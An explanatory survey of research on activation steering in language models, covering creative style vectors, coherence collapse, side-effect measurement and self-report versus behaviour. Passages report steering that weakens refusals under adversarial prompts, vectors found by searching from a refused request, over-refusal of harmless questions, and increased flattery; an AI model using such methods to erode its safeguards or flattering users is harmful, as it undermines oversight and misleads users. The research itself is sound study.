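In *Activation Steering for Creative Estrangement*, Vechtomova, French and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B towards strange literary prose in the manner of the film-makers Andrei Tarkovsky and David Lynch. They made the steering vector from 60 pairs of passages, one plain and one literary, and an AI judge scored the results from 1 to 5. Steering strengths from 2 to 6 made the prose richer but hardly any stranger. Between strengths 7.5 and 8, the strangeness score jumped from 2.5 to 3.5, while coherence fell from 3.8 to about 2.7. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern at lower strengths. The mystical voice in the role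 test also needed strong steering, which suggests that style need not change in proportion to steering strength.

Vechtomova and colleagues also added a second vector at the next layer, made from pairs that differed only in whether something impossible happened. Some stories then changed narrator partway through: "A single figure sat in the chair. I sit here." None of the pairs contained such a shift, and the researchers attribute it to the two vectors pulling the text in different directions. But many of the pairs were about doubles and unstable identities, so a change from "she" to "I" may simply express that theme and be part of the intended effect.

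### Game worlds that nobody asked for

Steering vectors can also come from a search with no target concept. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, a 2024 post, describes a method for training vectors at an early layer to change a later layer's activations as much as possible. The post reports 32 such vectors, trained on Qwen-14B-Chat using a single question that the model normally refuses to answer.

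Two of the 32 vectors made the model answer harmless questions as if they were about a game. With one, the game was Minecraft. Asked how to tame a cat, the unsteered model recommended patience and treats, while the steered model explained how to do it "in Minecraft" with raw fish. With the other, the game was the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons, and the model described mining for diamonds in terms of skill checks. Asked "Is there a diamond in the box?", the unsteered model said it had no information about a box, while the steered model said yes and valued the diamond at 10 gold pieces.

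These results show that adding one constant vector to a model's activations can change the world in which it interprets a question, even for questions that weren't used to find the vector. The Minecraft vector also made the model less accurate about the game. The steered model gave wrong instructions for taming a wolf, although the unsteered model correctly said that wolves need bones.

An arbitrary vector is unlikely to do this. According to the same post, random vectors of equal length usually only rephrased the unsteered answer, as did most of the 32. The choice of training question may also have contributed, since a model can answer a forbidden request by turning it into a game.

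### When fiction turns into an assistant

Steering can also move a model out of fiction. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (Wei, Cayley and colleagues, 2026) describes an art installation in which Llama 3.2 3B endlessly continues Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon*, about a steamer in a storm. The model generates 150 tokens at a time, prompted with its own recent passages.

An artist rated the novella's 529 paragraphs from calm to hurricane. The steering vector is the average activation on the 74 calmest passages minus the average on the 117 stormiest, so adding it makes the story calmer and subtracting it makes it stormier. Wei and colleagues compared four ways of making the story follow the artist's ratings. An AI judge counted a passage as degenerate if it became repetitive or garbled, left the story's world or switched to the assistant's voice.

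| Method | How it sets the intensity | Passages judged degenerate |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | It doesn't | 50% |
| Prompting | The prompt describes the target wind and sea | 44% |
| Static steering | The model writes one passage with the layer and strength that best fit the target | 65% |
| Adaptive steering | The model writes eight steered passages, and a probe that reads its activations picks the closest to the target | 58% |

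The assistant's voice appeared almost only under the two steered methods, even though every method used a system prompt that forbade breaking character. One passage began "I apologize for the inconsistencies in my previous responses", and others were refusals. Repetition and garbled language increased most under static steering. One scene of screaming men ended with the word "sailors" repeated over and over.

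A violent storm might cause refusals by itself, but the prompted runs also asked for "visceral, violent language" and rarely produced assistant behaviour. This suggests that steering is a cause, but the evidence is not conclusive because the prompted stories followed the target intensity much less closely. The count may also be too high, because the judge's rules classify first-person narration as assistant behaviour, even when a sailor starts telling the story as "I".

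The percentages don't carry over to single chat answers either, because degenerate passages make later ones more likely to be degenerate. Without correction, 82% of new passages were clean when the previous ten were clean, compared with 28% when all ten were degenerate. Wei and colleagues tried to counter this with a vector pointing away from degenerate text, but steering with it constantly made no detectable difference. Detecting degenerate passages and regenerating them raised the share of clean ones by about 15 percentage points.

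Danilov and colleagues interrupted stories in a similar way by steering with features that replace a character with a commenting assistant. In ongoing conversations, the assistant appeared only if the steering covered part of a later user message. Wei and colleagues steered only the newest token at each step, so something else probably made the assistant appear in *Typhoon*.

### How often does it happen?

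Much of this evidence is anecdotal. The evidence for game worlds comes from a few transcripts, and the oracular answers are selected samples. The role test counted mystical answers, but every prompt in it assigned a role and the vector was about roles. The counts for genre words and for *Typhoon* come from text that was already fiction. Unplanned verse has even less support, since all ten printed answers from Llama and Gemma are prose.

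Nobody appears to have counted how often an ordinary answer turns into fiction under a vector unrelated to role or style. Adarsh and colleagues came closest, using vectors for 11 behaviours such as seeking wealth. Across their models and datasets, steered answers contained more metaphor, ambiguity and contradiction than unsteered ones. This shows that a vector for an unrelated behaviour can make prose more figurative, but not that it can turn an answer into a story.

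Their method could have detected fictional framing. They first asked an AI judge to list any differences between the steered and unsteered answers in 288 pairs, which yielded 1,028 suggestions. They merged these into 26 properties and kept the 15 on which the judge agreed well enough with a human. Fictional framing is not among the 15, which suggests that it is uncommon at the steering strengths they used. However, they dropped the less frequent differences, so an occasional short story could have gone uncounted.

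## How do format and coherence break down as steering gets stronger?

As steering gets stronger, a typical answer first drifts from the question, then loses its structure, and finally turns into repetition or nonsense. Standard tests of a model's abilities often miss the early part of this decline. How much steering a model can take varies widely with the trait, the model and where researchers add the vector.

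### From usable text to nonsense

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) show the whole decline in a series of answers printed in *Steering at the Source*. They told Qwen2.5-7B to be humorous and asked it how to recycle household items. They added a humour vector at increasing strengths, and an AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for humour and for coherence.

| Steering strength | What the model wrote | Humour | Coherence |
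|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A list of real recycling advice with a joke in each item | 87.9 | 78.3 |
| 1.0 | Three numbered points, mostly about films and Bruce Willis | 91.2 | 45.6 |
| 1.5 | A list that starts with paper and bottles, then trails off into "like" and "no" | 86.9 | 10.7 |
| 2.0 | A confused sentence about a recycling container, then mostly "like" and "totally" | 68.8 | 2.2 |
| 2.5 | Mostly "like" and "no" almost from the start | 55.9 | 0.3 |

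As steering got stronger, the answer lost its topic before its format. At strength 1.0 it was still a numbered list, but it contained little of the advice. The list structure broke down at 1.5, and from 2.0 the text was mostly repetition. The humour score was only three points higher at 1.0 than without steering, and stronger steering made the answer both less coherent and less funny.

Other vectors produced different kinds of damage. When Izawa and colleagues asked for a post supporting a local bookshop, a vector for passion put much of the text in capitals at strength 1.5, though the judge still gave it about 85 for coherence. The least coherent version included the words "The book in our lives is burning down". A vector for a defeatist character did less harm. At strength 2.5, the reply about a missed deadline rambled but was still readable, scoring 37.1.

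People who compared the answers noticed that the incoherent ones often had whole words in capitals and no line breaks. This was most common with the passionate, humorous and sycophantic vectors. Izawa and colleagues suggest that these vectors amplify emotional intensity. If so, some of the format collapse is an exaggeration of the trait's style.

Steering can make a model invent facts while its text still reads well. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered 13 models as they summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers. One article described how, after criticism on social media, the airline Finnair had to retract a claim that it didn't fly over Ukraine. With a vector for positive sentiment at strength 1.5, Llama 3.2 1B wrote that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". Braun and colleagues found that models began inventing facts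 like this at lower strengths than those at which they began repeating themselves. Sentiment vectors caused more invented facts than readability vectors, which mainly change the wording.

The repeated words often come from the concept itself. In another example, the same model summarised an article about UK energy bills, which had risen by 55% in a decade. Braun and colleagues steered it with a toxicity vector in both directions:

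| Steering strength | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| −5 | Almost nothing but "and", with an occasional "thoughtful" or "warm" |
| −1.5 | An account of "positive trends" in family life that decays into "the positive and the and the supportive" |
| 0 | A fluent summary that contradicts itself about where households spend the most |
| 1.5 | Wrong figures, crude insults and "The article is a joke", twice |
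| 5 | One swear word, over and over |

The loops at both ends still express the intended concept, kindness in one direction and abuse in the other. A score that measures only the concept could therefore count them as successes.

### Amplifying a trait does more damage than suppressing it

Izawa and colleagues also measured the decline systematically, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They built vectors for six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating (making up facts), humorous, passionate and "loser" (defeatist). To get each vector, they took the difference in mean activations between answers written under five system prompts that called for the trait and answers written under five that called for a neutral manner. They added the vector to the residual stream on every token of the answer, at layers that earlier work had found most effective. For each setting, they averaged five runs of 200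 answers.

Amplifying a trait and suppressing it both reduced coherence, but amplifying reduced it sooner and more steeply. This was true for all six personas in both models. Vector length can't explain the difference, because the two directions used the same vector for each persona, with the sign reversed.

Izawa and colleagues propose that amplifying a trait pushes the model towards text it rarely writes, such as openly malicious advice. Suppressing the trait moves the model towards its normal, neutral manner, so damage begins only when the vector pushes it past that point. The energy-bill summaries fit this account. An ordinary news summary contains almost no toxicity to remove, and steering away from toxicity soon produced strange text.

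The coherence scores are reliable enough to support a large difference like this one. Three people compared pairs of answers, and on average they agreed with the judge about which was more coherent 91.7% of the time. However, one answer in each pair had scored above 80 and the other between 10 and 30, so this check provides little evidence about small differences. The judge's instructions also reserve a coherence score of 100 for answers without hallucinations, so part of the hallucination vector's apparent damage may be its intended effect.

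### What standard benchmarks miss

Many steering studies check for damage with standard benchmarks. Izawa and colleagues ran three on their steered models, and none gave a reliable early warning.

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic and professional subjects, changed by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at steering strengths where the written answers had become incoherent. A multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, which leaves almost no room for incoherence. In a long answer, each odd word becomes part of the input for the next one, so small errors can build up.

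The second was perplexity. Izawa and colleagues gave the steered answers to the unsteered model and measured how predictable it found them:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer and pᵢ is the probability that the unsteered model gives to token i. The perplexity is 4 if every token has a probability of 1/4, and about 1.1 if every token has a probability of 9/10. Lower perplexity is supposed to mean more fluent text, but a loop can be very predictable. After ten repetitions of "like", an eleventh is easy to predict. A good joke depends on a word that the reader doesn't expect, so it can have a higher perplexity than a loop.

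In Qwen, perplexity worsened by similar amounts in both steering directions, although coherence fell much faster when a trait was amplified. In Llama, perplexity followed coherence more closely, but not exactly. The 2023 experiments on GPT-2-XL measured perplexity only on existing text, so they couldn't detect loops in the model's own writing.

The third benchmark, IFEval, tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a set number of bullet points. Its scores fell modestly, but coherence collapsed at weaker steering. An answer can follow such an instruction and still make little sense. For example, the recycling answer about Bruce Willis would pass a test that required three numbered points. IFEval is better suited to detecting format collapse, when the structure of an answer starts to break down.

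The benchmark and coherence scores aren't fully comparable. For MMLU and IFEval, the models always generated the most likely next token. For the coherence test, they sampled tokens at random according to their probabilities, which gives an answer more chances to go wrong. This difference may explain some of the gap between the scores.

Measuring repetition can catch some of what perplexity misses. Braun and colleagues calculated what proportion of the two-word sequences in a summary were distinct, and in Llama 3.1 8B this was their most sensitive measure of fluency at moderate strengths. But this measure would not catch the false praise for Finnair, because that sentence is fluent and not repetitive. Scores based on overlap with a human-written summary could miss it too, since most of the other words might still match. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that their automated measures may not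 capture subtle factual errors.

### How much coherence steering costs on average

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, measured the damage across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including personality traits, harmful tendencies such as deception, character types such as pirates, public figures such as Marie Curie, and formatting habits such as double spacing. For each behaviour, they built a vector from 200 examples, added it at layer 15, and had an AI judge score the answers from 0 to 100. They compared steering with telling Llama or GPT-4 to adopt the behaviour.

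| Average score | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 49.3 | About 88 |
| Relevance to the question | 44.0 | 78.6 and 82.4 for the two models |

Steered answers often stopped addressing the user's question and showed only the steered behaviour. As the steering strength rose from 1 to 20, coherence and relevance fell steadily to nearly zero. The target trait grew at first, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined. The humour scores in the recycling example rose and fell in the same way, probably because incoherent text can't express a trait very well.

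These averages probably overstate how much careful steering degrades answers. Bas and Novak pooled the scores across all their trials. If those trials included the full range of strengths, many of them steered far past the useful point, and we should expect a low average. Bas and Novak also compared the steered answers with prompted answers, including some from GPT-4, a more capable model, and not with unsteered Llama alone.

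Steering did not always work well enough to justify the damage it did to the output. It scored 90.8 on target personality traits, compared with 87.9 for prompting Llama, but only 51.4 on public figures, compared with 89.1 for prompting. Bas and Novak argue that a vector can change a model's manner but can't supply the facts of someone's life. Their results for formatting were mixed. Vectors for capital letters often did worse than a prompt, even though Izawa and colleagues found that a vector for passion produced capitals unintentionally.

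Braun and colleagues found milder effects at low strengths in their summarisation study. They built each vector from 100 contrast pairs and tested strengths from −5 to 5, usually on 250 texts per setting. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering for sentiment at strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 left summaries about as close to the human-written ones as they were without steering. Beyond a strength of 2 in either direction, quality dropped substantially in all 13 models. Prompting for the same properties had a negligible effect on quality, but in small models it usually gave weaker control than steering.

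### The range of useful strengths

Sometimes no steering strength produces the intended effect without degrading the text. In Llama 3.1 8B, Braun and colleagues' toxicity vector made summaries toxic only at strengths of 2 and above, but quality had already dropped substantially above 1. They attribute this to safety training, which taught the model to avoid toxic text. When they combined the vector with a prompt that encouraged toxicity, Llama 3.2 3B produced toxic text at moderate strengths, so the limit applied to the vector used alone.

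The range of workable steering strengths can also be narrow when the text stays coherent. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could notice being steered. Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its activations, and asked it to report any such thought and its topic. Lindsey then added a vector for one word. To make the vector for "dust", Lindsey recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activation for other words.

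A trial succeeded if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the injected word, identified the word correctly and wrote coherently. Even at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded only about 20% of the time. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without steering, so the successes weren't lucky guesses.

Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. With weaker steering, the model usually reported nothing. With stronger steering, it showed what Lindsey calls "brain damage":

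- With the vector for "dust", it described "a faint, almost insignificant speck of dust" as if it could see one.
- With "vegetables", it wrote that "fruits and vegetables are good for me", which Lindsey classes as a loss of identity.
- With "poetry", it ignored the question and began to talk about poetry.

Stronger steering still often produced garbled text. The "vegetables" answer also shifts the persona, since it implies that the speaker eats. Different kinds of side effects can therefore appear at the same strength.

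The range is narrow partly because the model had the difficult task of registering the concept and still writing about it sensibly. On unrelated yes-or-no questions, a strength of 2 caused no incoherence, and the model mentioned the injected word more often as the strength rose. A researcher who only wanted the word to appear could have used a wider range of strengths.

A 2026 post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, suggests that the range of useful steering strengths may shrink as models grow. Its author tried to make Gemma 3 models incorrectly answer the question "What type of bird is a caracara?" (it is a falcon). The steering vector came from the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk" in a sentence about the caracara. At each strength, the author recorded how often the answer contained "owl" and how badly the model did on five simple programming questions. The useful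 range, or "viable steering window", was the set of strengths at which the model named an owl but could still write code.

The smaller models had a range of steering strengths at which they called the caracara an owl and stayed coherent. The larger models had no such range because they became incoherent first. In a later test of the three smallest models with questions about geography and planets, the range again shrank as the models got bigger.

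This is weak evidence of a general trend. The author tested the largest models on only one factual question, used a very simple form of steering, and admits they may not be very good at it. The author also suspects that a well-known fact is especially hard to override because larger models may store it redundantly across many layers.

Braun and colleagues found almost the opposite. Their larger models, including Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters, responded more strongly to steering and lost less quality. Both results could hold if the effect of model size depends on what the steering is meant to change. Writing a more cheerful summary doesn't require a model to contradict facts it has learned well, but calling a caracara an owl does. Larger models may therefore have a wider range of usable steering strengths for style but a narrower one for false beliefs.

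### Is the collapse inherent or a matter of tuning?

Some collapse is inherent to strong steering. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that steering at every position overwhelms the prompt once it is strong enough. Izawa and colleagues steered only the answer, which the proof doesn't cover, but their strongest steering had much the same result.

Whether the damage starts before the intended effect is strong enough depends heavily on tuning, including the choice of layer. Izawa and colleagues found that the loss of coherence in Qwen3-30B varied with the layer they steered. In Gemma 3 12B, coherence did not drop even when the trait reached its maximum, but they steered the output of the attention layers in that model instead of the residual stream. Neither of the other two studies searched for the best layer. Bas and Novak used layer 15 for everything, and Braun and colleagues chose middle-to-late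 layers by rule of thumb.

When Bas and Novak built a vector for a vegan persona from more examples, the collapse came only at higher strengths. They suggest that averaging over more examples removes noise from the vector. If so, some of the damage in other studies comes from small datasets. However, Bas and Novak show this result for only one persona.

Choosing a strength takes trial and error. Bas and Novak found that a larger difference between the positive and negative examples did not predict better steering across the 50 behaviours (a correlation of −0.045). A strength that suits one trait can ruin another, as the passion and humour examples at 1.5 show.

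Where a model is steered can matter even more. Izawa and colleagues calculated the average trait score that a method could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. For humour in Qwen2.5-7B, under neutral system prompts, this score was 17.8 out of 100 when they steered the residual stream and 60.7 when they steered only three attention heads, small components that move information between tokens.

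Better tuning has not removed the trade-off between control and coherence, however. Izawa and colleagues steered the residual stream at layers that earlier work had found effective, and coherence still collapsed. Braun and colleagues tried switching the vector off for any token whose activation already lay further along the target direction than the average positive example. This improved quality but weakened control. Bas and Novak's average coherence of 49.3 therefore overstates how much coherence steering must sacrifice, but in small models such as Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, strong control through the residual stream usually does make the output worse.

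## How are side effects measured, and can they be predicted?

Most steering studies look for only a few side effects, chosen in advance. Ong and colleagues searched more widely by steering three models towards each of 67 behaviours and scoring the answers on all 67. Steering towards one behaviour typically changed a third to a half of the others. They could predict the direction of the largest expected changes about seven times in ten, using only the unsteered model. But the 67 behaviours don't include claiming to be human or habitually answering with a story, and other large test sets have almost the same gap.

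### Collecting the answers

Ong and colleagues used Gemma 3 4B and 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The behaviours they studied come from seven areas of an assistant's work, including coding, tutoring and customer support. Some concern how the model writes, such as using humour or analogies, and others concern what it does, such as asking a clarifying question or writing tests for its own code.

A prompt can reveal a change in behaviour only if it gives that behaviour a chance to appear. An answer about tardigrades, for instance, won't show whether a model can calm an angry customer. Ong and colleagues therefore wrote 96 prompts, 16 in each of six categories: ambiguous requests ("Book me a flight"), coding problems, questions about a supplied document, upset or angry messages, creative writing tasks, and requests that sound risky.

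For each vector, they then found the widest range of strengths at which the sampled answers stayed readable. An answer counted as unreadable if its perplexity rose by more than 20% or if it was heavily repetitive. They sampled four answers per prompt at each of five evenly spaced strengths in that range, which gave 1,920 answers per vector, and the judge scored each one on every behaviour.

### Calculating one side effect

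Suppose the vector is for thoroughness and the judge is scoring how openly the model admits uncertainty. Here are invented average scores for one prompt, with strengths chosen to make the arithmetic easy:

| Steering strength α | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score s | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| α × s | −3.6 | −1.9 | 0 | 2.2 | 5.0 |

Ong and colleagues fit the straight line that comes closest to the scores. Its slope is

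slope = Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)²

where ᾱ is the average strength, which is 0 here. The top of the fraction is the sum of the last row, 1.7. The bottom is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10. The slope is therefore 0.17 points per unit of strength. The range from −2 to 2 is 4 units wide, so the change over the whole range is 4 × 0.17 = 0.68 points. Simply subtracting the lowest-strength score from the highest would give 0.7, but the line uses all five scores, so one odd answer matters less.

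Averaging the slopes of all 96 prompts gives one entry in what Ong and colleagues call the cross-effect matrix. This is a table with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each scored one. To check that an entry isn't just noise, they compare the average slope with how much the slopes vary from prompt to prompt:

t = average slope / (standard deviation of the slopes / √96)

If the slopes averaged 0.17 with a standard deviation of 0.5, t would be about 3.3, a value that chance alone would produce about once in a thousand times.

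They ran 3,432 of these tests on each Gemma model. With the usual 5% threshold, about 170 would pass by chance even if steering had no side effects. They therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter threshold so that no more than about 5% of the effects that pass should be false alarms. They also dropped any vector that did not reliably change its target behaviour, which left 52 vectors for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen.

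### What steering changed

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs passed the test, depending on the model, which is an average of 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards initiative (offering suggestions nobody asked for) affected 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent affected only 9.

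The largest effects in that model were close to or above one point. Steering towards minimal answers reduced the use of examples by 0.92 points, which is unsurprising. A vector for explaining policies clearly raised initiative by 1.09 points and made advertising copy 0.89 points less punchy, changes that are harder to count as part of the intended effect.

A random vector, by contrast, changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength. This suggests that the side effects come from the particular vectors and not from disturbing the model in general. But the control covered only six combinations and one random seed, too few to rule out that an occasional random vector has a large effect, like the one that removed Qwen's disclaimers in Maczan's study.

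One pattern, a shift towards either terse or more elaborate answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation in the matrix. The more elaborate answers had more suggestions, examples and background. Many vectors with quite different purposes shifted answers in one of these two directions.

The judge could have created this pattern by tending to give related behaviours similar scores. To check, Ong and colleagues scored unsteered answers in the same way, and the strongest pattern there explained only 8.6% to 10% of the variation. Length doesn't fully explain the pattern either, as it accounted for at most 19% of the variation in the steering effects. The side effects also go beyond elaboration, since at least 80% of the significant effects still pointed the same way after the researchers removed the main pattern.

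The human check on the judge is a bigger worry. One of the researchers rated 20 answers for each of 15 important behaviours, starting from drafts written by a language model. The judge's ordering agreed with the researcher's well enough to pass only for detecting harmful intent, empathy, writing for beginners and using analogies. Initiative and the use of examples, which are central to the main pattern, did not pass. The broad finding that side effects are common probably still holds, but I would not rely on any single number for initiative.

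### Why similar vectors can have opposite side effects

In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards admitting uncertainty made answers less thorough, even though steering towards thoroughness made the model admit more uncertainty. This may be because a thorough answer has room for caveats, while an answer full of caveats covers less ground.

Such reversals were fairly common. Among pairs with a significant effect in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign. Stricter tests on these pairs confirmed all 39 in Gemma 3 4B, 89 of the 90 that Ong and colleagues could test in Gemma 3 12B, and 46 of 53 in Qwen.

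This is a problem for the usual way of guessing side effects, which is to compare two steering vectors by cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

Cosine similarity is the same whichever vector comes first, so it makes the same prediction for the effect of thoroughness steering on uncertainty and the effect of uncertainty steering on thoroughness. For example, if the thoroughness vector were (1, 0) and the uncertainty vector were (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1, their cosine similarity would be 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6 in either order. When the true effects have opposite signs, one of the two predictions must be wrong. Across the three models, the best of several versions of this measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

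### Forecasting side effects without steering

Ong and colleagues' own forecast treats the two behaviours differently. It represents the steered behaviour by its steering vector, v, and the affected behaviour by a probe, r. A probe is a simple formula that estimates a behaviour's score from the model's activations, in this case four or five layers after the steering layer. The forecast also needs a matrix, W, that estimates how activations at the steering layer will look by the time they reach the probe. The predicted side effect is

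forecast = (Wv) · r

In the invented example, suppose W leaves the first number unchanged and doubles the second. Suppose also that the probe for thoroughness is (1, −0.5) and the probe for uncertainty is (0.5, 1).

| Steered behaviour | Vector after W | Affected behaviour | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | (1, 0) | Admitting uncertainty | 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 = +0.5 |
| Admitting uncertainty | (0.6, 1.6) | Thoroughness | 0.6 × 1 + 1.6 × (−0.5) = −0.2 |

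The two forecasts now have opposite signs, although the cosine similarity of the vectors hasn't changed.

Ong and colleagues trained the probes and W on between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered answers per model, less than 2% as many as the steered answers used for each matrix. They predicted the side effects of each behaviour without using any of that behaviour's measured effects. Among the tenth of pairs with the largest predicted effects, the predicted direction was correct 68% to 78% of the time. Always guessing the more common direction would have been correct 50% to 58% of the time.

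The new forecast's advantage over cosine similarity is less clear. On the same kind of test, cosine similarity got 66% to 75% of directions right, and the difference could be due to chance. Cosine similarity fails on opposite-signed pairs, but this lowers its score only a little because most pairs aren't of that kind. The new forecast did rank side effects better overall, and it works for behaviours that have no usable steering vector.

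The method also predicts the direction of side effects much better than their size. The top tenth of its predictions included only about a fifth of the largest real effects, although it got the direction right for at least 90% of those it caught. The cruder method of listing the behaviours that had changed most under other vectors found large effects more reliably. Some behaviours seem easy to change whatever the vector is for.

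Most of the remaining error came from the probes. When Ong and colleagues steered the model and used the real change in activations in place of Wv, the forecasts improved only modestly. The probes were trained on ordinary text, and steering can produce activations unlike any that ordinary text produces. The main results cover only 37 to 46 of the 67 behaviours, because they exclude those the probes couldn't detect reliably. The forecasts are a sensible way to decide which side effects to test for first, but they can't replace the tests.

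### Side effects on safety and judgment

Many of the behaviours Ong and colleagues studied concern how an assistant writes an answer. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) focused on safety. They steered three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters with five methods, targeting refusal, hallucination or social bias, and measured the results on 18 datasets.

They use two summary scores. For a test scored from 0 to 1, effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved:

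effectiveness = (steered − unsteered) / (1 − unsteered)

A rise from 0.8 to 0.9 therefore counts as 50%, and a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 as 12.5%. Entanglement, their term for side effects, is the typical size of the changes on all the other tests:

entanglement = √(average of (steered − unsteered)²)

Squaring stops a gain on one test from cancelling a loss on another, but the resulting score doesn't distinguish gains from losses or show which tests changed. For example, a model that shifts by 0.1 on each of nine tests has an entanglement of 0.1, and so does one that shifts by 0.3 on one test and stays the same on the other eight.

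Scores for social behaviours, such as flattering the user or prolonging a conversation, worsened the most, by up to 76%. Vectors aimed at refusal lowered scores on everyday moral judgment by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers anywhere from 25% towards the right to 28% towards the left, depending on the model. Reasoning scores held up well, so testing only reasoning would have missed these side effects.

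Side effects depended on how a vector was made as well as on its target. In Llama 3.1 8B, two vectors targeted the same kind of hallucination, unsupported claims. One vector reduced another kind, contradicting the supplied text, while the other made it worse. A list of side effects for "the hallucination vector" would therefore be misleading, because different methods produce different vectors.

Siu and colleagues picked one layer and strength for each vector, after rejecting settings that changed the model's predictions too much on ordinary prompts. Yang and colleagues instead tested a range of strengths and plotted the intended effect against the side effects. This comparison is fairer, since a method can look harmless at one strength just because it has little effect at that strength. On both Gemma 2 models they tested, no activation steering method produced a stronger intended effect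 than a well-written prompt without also producing larger side effects.

In tests on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the vectors often still had the intended effect, but the answers lost more relevance and fluency than they did in English. An English-only test could therefore make a vector look safer than it is.

### Three kinds of specificity

Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, sort side effects by how closely they relate to the target. They ask whether steering preserves:

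- fluency and unrelated abilities (general specificity)
- behaviour closely related to the target (control specificity)
- that related behaviour when the prompts are unusual or adversarial (robust specificity).

The test case was a model that refuses harmless questions because they sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Across five methods and four models, steering led the models to answer 4 to 32 percentage points more of these questions. Steering mostly preserved general abilities, except that one method cut Qwen 2.5 7B's score on a knowledge exam from 0.62 to 0.33. The models also refused plainly harmful requests about as often as before, but every method weakened these refusals under adversarial prompts, lowering safety scores by 5 to 30 percentage points.

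Few earlier studies would have detected this. Goyal and Daumé reviewed twelve steering methods and benchmarks and found that eight included tests of general specificity, two included tests of control specificity, and none included tests of robust specificity.

Their scheme also suits persona shifts. For a cheerfulness vector, general specificity would mean the model still writes fluently and gets facts right. Control specificity would mean it still identifies itself as an AI when a user asks, and robust specificity would mean it still does so during a role-play or a long, emotional conversation. The role test by Lu and colleagues is close to a test of robust specificity, but their vector was meant to change the persona.

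### How a good score can hide a side effect

A single score can improve for the wrong reason. In a 2025 workshop paper, *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues steered models to reduce social bias. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in models with only pre-training, as intended, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype.

An overall score can miss the difference. Suppose a test sorts 100 answers into three groups and reports the share that are relevant and free of stereotypes.

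| | Stereotyped | Relevant, no stereotype | Unrelated | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 40 | 40 | 20 | 40% |
| Pre-trained model, steered | 20 | 60 | 20 | 60% |
| Fine-tuned model, steered | 40 | 60 | 0 | 60% |

Both steered models score 60%, but the fine-tuned one gives as many stereotyped answers as before. Only the separate counts show that the vector did not change the behaviour it targeted. Raedler and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning brings unrelated behaviours closer together in the model's activations.

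*Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) describes a related problem. Some bias tests offer "unknown" as an answer, which is correct when the text doesn't say who did something. Steering against bias can make "unknown" the most likely choice even when the text does say and the correct answer names a group. The model then seems less prejudiced partly because it chooses "unknown" more often. The scoring rule matters too, since summing the log-probabilities of the words in each option reversed several of the effects.

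### Does a model's account of itself match what it does?

Many persona measurements rely on asking the model about itself. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a vector that changes a model's answers to such questions also changes its behaviour.

Two gambling games measured behaviour. In one, the player turns over cards for a reward but risks hitting a losing card. In the other, each pump of a balloon earns more until the balloon bursts. Two questionnaires measured self-report, one about willingness to take risks and one about personality in general. Four open-weight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters each completed the games and questionnaires separately, so that answers in one couldn't influence the other.

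Kocielnik and colleagues built steering vectors in nine ways and compared each with random vectors at the same strength. They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of the random vectors. The table shows how many combinations of method, model and test passed this threshold.

| What the vector came from | Behaviour in the games | Answers to the questionnaires |
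|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-taking or cautious people | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| The model's own risky and cautious moves | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

Vectors derived from descriptions changed what the models said about themselves but not how they played, even when the steering was stronger. Vectors derived from the models' own moves changed how they played but not what they said about themselves. The two groups of vectors were nearly at right angles, and removing the small component they shared barely weakened the effect on play.

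Vectors made from instructions seemed to change both, but much of their effect on the games came from cues about quantity, such as "as many cards as possible". Removing those and other surface cues left only 32% of the effect.

Kocielnik and colleagues combined a vector that changed how the model played the games with one that changed its questionnaire answers, pointing them in opposite directions. In 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model, the questionnaire answers then indicated more risk-taking while the play became more cautious, or the reverse.

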